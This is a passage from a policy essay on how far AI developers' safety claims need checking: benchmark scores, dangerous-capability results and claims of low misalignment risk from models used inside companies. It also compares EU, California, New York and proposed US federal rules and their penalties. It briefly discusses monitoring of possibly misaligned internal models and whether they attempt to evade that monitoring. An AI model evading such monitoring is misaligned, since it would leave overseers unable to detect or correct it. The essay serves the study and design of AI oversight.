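With the same invented figures, replacing the lenient check with the strict one would avoid approving five unsafe models in every hundred tested (0.10 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.05). If each unsafe release causes a loss of L, the strict check saves an average of 0.05 × L per model tested. If it costs an extra $500,000, it is worthwhile when L is above $10 million. If it also delays the release at a cost of $40 million, L has to be above about $800 million. A faulty customer-service model probably wouldn't cause that much damage, but a model that helped someone release a dangerous virus easily could.

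The level of assurance a claim needs depends on how easily others can check it, as well as on the stakes. Self-attestation is adequate, even for a high-stakes claim, when outsiders can easily repeat the test soon after publication, because the developer's reputation then gives it a reason to be honest. It is also adequate when an error would do little harm and be easy to reverse. The developer still has to publish the version, the settings and all the runs so that outsiders can repeat the test.

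A developer's incentives determine which mistakes its own staff are likely to miss. A developer that admits its model has crossed a danger threshold is usually acting against its own interest, so readers can believe the admission without an audit. They need more evidence for the claim that the new safeguards work, because that claim lets the developer release the model anyway. When a low score benefits the developer, an independent validator should try to get a higher one.

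An evaluation can still be checked when secrecy prevents the public from repeating it. For example, a government laboratory or a few cleared specialists can run a weapons-related test whose questions would be dangerous to publish. If the secret evidence is mainly records and arguments, peer review may be more useful than new tests, provided the reviewers can see the originals. Peer review is adequate when the main doubt is whether the evidence supports the conclusion and reviewers have good reason to think the evidence is accurate and complete.

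A claim about a model whose weights and software stay fixed can remain valid for months, but a claim about how a company uses its models may be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include their assumptions and to lapse automatically when any of those stops being true. If the relevant facts are both secret and constantly changing, only embedded assessment is likely to stay current.

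### A public benchmark score

Suppose a developer announces that its new model solves 75% of the tasks in a public coding benchmark. The figure may affect which model customers buy, but they can switch if the model disappoints them. The developer has a strong incentive to inflate the score, but it has a good chance of being caught because anyone with a modest budget can rerun the benchmark once the model is on sale.

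Self-attestation is enough for a score on a public benchmark, as long as the developer publishes the settings and reports every variant it tested. An AAL-1 audit, which Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate would cost $300,000 to $600,000, would be a poor use of scarce auditors. It would be better for several outsiders to rerun the benchmark after release, and for one of them to test the model on new questions of the same kind, in case it learned the published ones in training.

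Self-attestation wouldn't have been enough for OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath in December 2024, because outsiders couldn't repeat the test until months later. Before release, a score like that needs an independent run on questions the developer hasn't seen. A customer about to sign a large contract based on the score could reasonably ask for one.

### A dangerous ability below a threshold

The claim that a model solved 12% of a set of dangerous tasks, below the threshold of 20%, resembles the coding score, but nearly every condition is different. An error could lead to deaths, the developer benefits from a low result, outsiders usually can't get access to the version without safeguards, and the questions may be too dangerous to publish.

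Independent validation is therefore necessary, and a short AAL-1 audit is probably too weak. It could support the statement that standard methods found no sign of the ability, but the claim is about what the model can do with the best available methods. Testing that claim calls for mostly AAL-2 conditions, in which the evaluator can turn off every safeguard, rerun some of the developer's tests, and spend enough time and computing power to try to beat the developer's score.

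Somebody also has to examine the threshold itself. For a biological threshold, this would require specialists who know which steps are hard in a real laboratory. They can work from the developer's argument, and not all of them need access to the model.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on how far the result is from the threshold. Six successes in 50 tasks, or 12%, is too close to a 20% threshold to justify a shorter check. A shorter check might be enough if the model solved none of 500 tasks and evaluators with generous budgets couldn't get it to solve any either. The conclusion should lapse if the developer trains the model further or gives it better tools, because either could bring out an ability that the evaluators didn't find.

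### Low misalignment risk inside the company

Now suppose the developer claims that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models working inside the company is low. The developer may let its models write code and run experiments with few human checks. Outsiders can't repeat months of internal use, and the models and their permissions keep changing. The stakes are as high as in the weapons example, and an unfavourable finding could interrupt the company's own research.

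Even if a company's finished flagship model behaved perfectly in tests, an auditor would learn little about the other models in use. Evaluators also have to find out which models the company runs, what each can access, who reads the alerts and what has already gone wrong. Only embedded assessment comes close to providing this information, and it should include peer review of the company's argument.

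At AAL-2, evaluators would examine samples of these records. The samples could show that monitoring works where they looked, but not that the company had no other risky system. Confidence about the whole company requires something close to AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues considered very difficult in January. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 provide some of what AAL-3 needs, but not full access.

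A developer can't yet offer the level of assurance that suits this claim, so it should make a narrower claim. It could state that evaluators examined a named set of systems between two dates and found no attempt to evade monitoring. It should also list what they couldn't examine. Governments could also restrict internal use until better checks exist, on the grounds that adequate assurance is lacking. The choice depends partly on how likely one thought a catastrophe was before the check. In the illustrative calculation, a 1% prior with the lenient check leaves a smaller risk than a 10% prior with the strict one.

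### What current rules require

European rules come closest to requiring outside tests of frontier models. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A signatory can skip the outside test if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also skip the test if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

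Both exceptions are understandable, but they could weaken the rule where it matters most. A comparison with an earlier model carries forward any error in that model's assessment. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5 has the same weakness. Qualified evaluators are also hardest to find for the most specialised risks.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and exam marking, a provider checks its own system and declares that it conforms. Biometric systems must be assessed by an outside organisation, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often involve a notified body. These routes cover particular uses, so they wouldn't lead anyone to check a developer's claim about misalignment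 inside the company.

California's SB 53 relies much more on developers' own statements. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report on their models' risks, including how much they involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to involve any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report adds that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

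SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives a developer's self-attestation some legal force, but the prohibition would do little about a team that stopped testing too soon in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Illinois has passed a related law, SB 315, which starts in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). All three state laws require safety frameworks,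 transparency reports and incident reporting (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). A proposed second version of New York's law would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026).

These rules also differ in which dangers they cover. Brundage and colleagues judged that the EU Code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. They judged that SB 53 and the RAISE Act fully cover only information security and do not cover social harms.

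Bills proposed in Congress go further than any of these states have, but none has passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, with independent verification organisations doing the testing. The FRONTIER Act would also rely on such organisations, but has no binding federal safety standards.

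The July version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, matched the check to the developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It required large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years also had to retain a licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. That organisation had to judge whether the company's precautions made a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than whether the company followed its framework, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

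| Rule or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Penalty or sanction |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; the European Commission has been able to fine model providers under the AI Act since August 2026 | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Originally due in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for products; in November 2025 the Commission proposed delays to as late as December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products | For most breaches by companies, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
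| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, revised since July | July version: up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service | The government could refuse to approve a release |
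| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Civil penalties; the government could block a release |

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. In the earlier example, an honest result would have delayed a release at a cost of $40 million, so misreporting would still be profitable with a $1 million fine, even if detection were certain. IAPP's *A view from DC* contrasts the state caps with the daily fines in an earlier draft from Congress. At $1 million a day and a 20% chance of detection, a single violation would have to continue for 200 days before the expected fine reached $40 million. The EU's maximum fine grows with the company because it is a percentage of turnover. It would be €600 million for a developer with €20 billion in turnover, but a rule with a large fine is still weak if the company can satisfy it with a poor test.

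The power to delay a release may therefore deter developers more than a fine. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act want both civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months. Developers may release several generations of models in that time.

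The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. A developer could comply with a three-week review or a year of embedded assessment, but the two would justify very different levels of confidence.

### The case against the highest level everywhere

A coalition of advocacy groups wrote in a letter published by ARI (2026) that audits must be mandatory and independent, because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues add that if only the careful companies pay for audits, they may fall behind the careless ones. These are good reasons for a compulsory minimum, but they don't show that every claim needs the most demanding check.

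Cost is the most obvious limit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year. Leading developers could afford that, but the US government might not. Its testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls too small to assess models systematically. If AAL-3 cost $3 million a year per developer, checking five developers would take the whole budget. A small company with one specialised model might have to give up if it faced the same requirement as OpenAI.

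Skilled assessors are even scarcer than money. A specialist who spends a month confirming a coding score cannot work on a biology assessment during that time. The Pentagon's tiered CMMC programme also faced a possible shortage of assessors. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch. Brundage and colleagues prefer mainly private auditors under public oversight, because governments struggle to recruit and keep experts. With so few laboratories, either system could seriously check their most dangerous claims, but not every claim they publish.

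A shortage of evaluators can also make a strict rule meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would let developers go ahead if it missed a deadline. An understaffed CAISI would then in effect approve models by missing deadlines. Without the deadline, the same shortage would delay safe releases and possibly safety fixes. If a developer discovers that its filters aren't working, letting it repair them right away and auditing the repair afterward would be safer than making it wait months for an auditor.

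Deeper access also creates security risks. A thief who steals a model's weights from an evaluator could use the model without the developer's safeguards. Evaluators who work for several companies may accidentally pass on secrets. Secure computing environments can reduce these risks. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested one, but Brundage and colleagues note that these trials used only small systems outside real operations. If an outsider can check a claim through a public API, giving anyone access to the weights would add risk for almost no benefit.

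People may trust the most thorough audit too much. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less. In the Bayes example, a check that caught every unsafe model outside the blind spot would still leave a risk of about 2.8%. A government that read "very high assurance" might relax other precautions, such as limits on what the model can access, and these might be the only protection against what the auditors had missed.

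Regulators could instead start with a moderate check and require a deeper one after a serious incident, a result close to a threshold, or a refusal to hand over records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Companies would then have a reason to open their records, because keeping them closed would lead to a worse report.
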